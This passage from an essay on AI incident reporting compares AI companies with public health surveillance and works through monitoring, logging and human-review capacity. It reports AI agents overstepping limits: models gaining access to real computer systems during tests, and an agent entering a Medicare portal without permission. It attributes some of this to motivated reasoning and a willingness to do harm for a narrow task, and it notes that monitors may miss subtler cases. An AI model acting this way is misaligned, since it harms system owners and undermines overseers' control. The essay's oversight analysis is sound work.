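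In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the blogger thezvi objects more broadly that a company is "sitting on a time bomb" if it keeps patching one problem at a time. The post quotes Dean W. Ball of OpenAI, who sees careful measurement and monitoring as the solution. OpenAI has some evidence for Ball's view, since it found that improving a model on tests built from real incidents also made its behaviour safer in later use. But this evidence comes from the same monitors that could be missing the subtler cases, so it only partly answers the objection.

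A second difference is that the company behind an AI agent usually holds the logs, decides what counts as an incident, and chooses what to publish. In an outbreak, a doctor, a journalist or a neighbouring country can contradict the government. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September 2026 alongside six reports, set out a voluntary reporting process. The reports are useful, but outsiders cannot tell how many cases the company left out.

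Outsiders sometimes discover incidents through their own testing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which the company's models gained access to real computer systems during tests, and a further one that the UK's AI Security Institute reported from its own testing. Anthropic also planned an independent review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Companies should make such reviews routine by giving an outside body monthly counts of sessions, alarms and confirmed cases, and letting it choose which logs to read.

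There is also no laboratory test for the cause of AI misbehaviour. Anthropic attributed its incidents to poor operational security and to two problems with the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. No test can determine how much each contributed. But WHO does not require a diagnosis before it calls something an event, and AI companies do not need one either. A company can often establish from logs that an agent entered a system without permission, which is enough to verify the event and warn the system's owner. The company can investigate the cause afterwards.

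Where a decision depends on judgement, two reviewers could classify the same cases without seeing each other's answers. If they agree on 90 per cent of cases but would agree on 80 per cent by chance, kappa is only 0.5, and the company should tighten its definitions before it publishes trends.

AI companies can keep far better records than public health agencies. A company can record every action its agents take, keep the sessions its filters reject, and count exactly how much its systems are used. Using such records, investigators were able to date the Medicare breach to within an hour, nearly two months after it happened.

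These logs cover only the company's side of an incident. OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had read personal information, but Australia had to do its own forensic investigation to learn what had happened on its servers. Logs are also of little use if nobody reviews them, or if the company's monitoring doesn't cover the system that caused the harm.

### Whether people can keep up

Some harm will happen before anyone can review it. The agent entered the Medicare portal within about an hour, early in the morning in Australia. A review 30 minutes after the session would have been too late to prevent the breach, though it could have let OpenAI warn Australia the same day. The first response therefore has to be automatic. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* combines monitoring with sandboxes, which confine a model to a closed environment, and with safeguards that block actions.

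Volume is an even stronger argument against relying on human review. OpenAI's retrospective search covered "billions" of runs, and a person who spent one second on each would need about 32 years to check one billion. The ten reviewers in the design above would soon fall behind if usage grew. With ten times as many sessions and the same filters, the company would need about 80 reviewers. Better filters alone could not solve the problem, because even with no false alarms, the 171 real cases a day at that volume would take 43 hours to review, and ten reviewers have only 36 hours a day between them.

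But many of the 171 cases will have the same cause, such as a badly written instruction or a fault in one model, so reviewers do not have to treat each case as a separate problem. If software sorts the cases into 15 groups, the same ten people can spend more than two hours a day on each group. They would need to read a few cases from every group, including the least typical, since a serious case could be hidden among routine ones. Unlike hiring more reviewers, fixing a shared cause would also reduce the next day's alarms.

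Software can therefore do most of the reading and all of the immediate pausing, while people investigate causes, test the filters, and decide whom to warn. Decisions about whom to warn are few enough for people to make promptly. The number of runs OpenAI had to search may explain why it took up to 54 days to find the Medicare breach. It is a much weaker explanation for the next 29 days, when OpenAI knew about the breach but had not told Australia.
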